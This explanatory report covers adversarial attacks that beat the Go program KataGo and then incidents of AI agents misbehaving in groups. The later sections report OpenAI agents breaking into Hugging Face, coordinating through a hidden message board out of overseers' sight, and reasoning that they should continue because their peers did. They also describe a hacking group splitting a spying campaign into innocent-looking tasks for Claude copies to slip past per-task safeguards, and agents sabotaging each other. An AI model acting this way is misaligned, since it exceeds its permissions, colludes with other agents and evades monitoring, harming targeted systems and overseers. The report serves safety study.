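The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough search to beat the best human players.

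The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

The attack also worked on other strong programs, though less often when the attacker had trained only on KataGo. That attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although a player that weak would be expected to win none.

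KataGo did better when it searched more positions per move, but it still lost 72 per cent of its games when it searched ten million, about 2,400 times as many as before. Searching that many takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

### Defences that fail against new attackers

KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47 per cent of games with a variation of the same trick.

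Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for longer by then. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new way to win and the defender learned to stop it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with some version of the ring trick.

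| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the programs differ in strength and the researchers used different amounts of computing power for the attacks. They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games, but only when KataGo examined few positions per move.

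The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But a small change to the ring could make the attack work again, even though a person who understood the trick would hardly notice the difference.

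Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds the positions it misjudges. Training against a wider variety of opponents might help, as might updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it, but neither remedy is yet proven in Go.

These results show that an agent's high average skill doesn't guarantee safety against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to study the game, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these faults before. KataGo's excellent record in ordinary games didn't reveal them, because ordinary opponents had no reason to create the positions it handled worst and would reach them only by chance.

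A safeguard that stops an agent when it is uncertain would not have helped here, because KataGo predicted an almost certain win. A driverless car with a similar blind spot might drive into a situation that an attacker had prepared without triggering such a safeguard.

The danger may be smaller outside Go, because the attackers could query the network without limit and the victim usually stayed the same while they practised. A Go program also has to keep playing, while a drone can land or keep its distance from anything that behaves oddly. But a Go player can only place a stone or pass, so an attacker has far fewer options than it would on a road or on the internet. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside Go.

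The attacks also show a drawback of letting rivals read each other's programs. If a firm publishes its drone's software to make its promises believable, an attacker can practise on a copy. The firm could reduce that risk by publishing only a short program that decides who gives way and keeping the software that recognises other drones private.

### Whether safe agents can form unsafe groups

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through channels OpenAI hadn't intended, including a hidden message board. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it, according to Anderson.

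Anderson concludes from this and other incidents that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each of its members is safe. For example, suppose a company lets each of its ten agents delete up to a tenth of a shared archive. If each agent deletes a different tenth, they will delete the whole archive without breaking the rule.

In a similar real case from 2025, a hacking group used Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and give them to other copies of Claude. Safeguards that checked each task separately did not detect the campaign's purpose. Because people planned the campaign, it shows that someone can misuse a group of agents, but not that a group will become dangerous by itself.

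The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears. Anderson notes that agents probably wouldn't have found the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. So the agents may not have been safe to begin with. But they did share attack methods, so the group could do things some members might not have managed alone. To measure how much the group added, someone would have to run the same test with agents that couldn't communicate.

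Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions supports the more modest claim that agents that aren't safe in every situation can easily seem safe to a developer who tests them one at a time. The agents attacked each other, but each had an ordinary programming job, and a test of one working alone would have found no sabotage because there would have been no other agent to sabotage.

Anderson also cites a study which found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Another study found that harmful ideas can spread from agent to agent, but that this is currently easy to prevent. Anderson expects groups that escape control to develop more ambitious goals, because an agent with a big goal needs more help. The Hugging Face agents, however, kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test.

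Training agents to cooperate more won't solve the problem by itself, because the deference that prevents a fight over a shared program can also lead an agent to join an attack. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Agents that stick to their own instructions would be harder to recruit, but they might also be slower to agree to a truce.

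Developers could test for these problems before release by putting agents in groups where some have conflicting instructions and others try to mislead the rest. Anderson reports that such tests are rare. In the safety documents that companies publish with new models, he found only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of how well copies of Claude Opus 5 work together.
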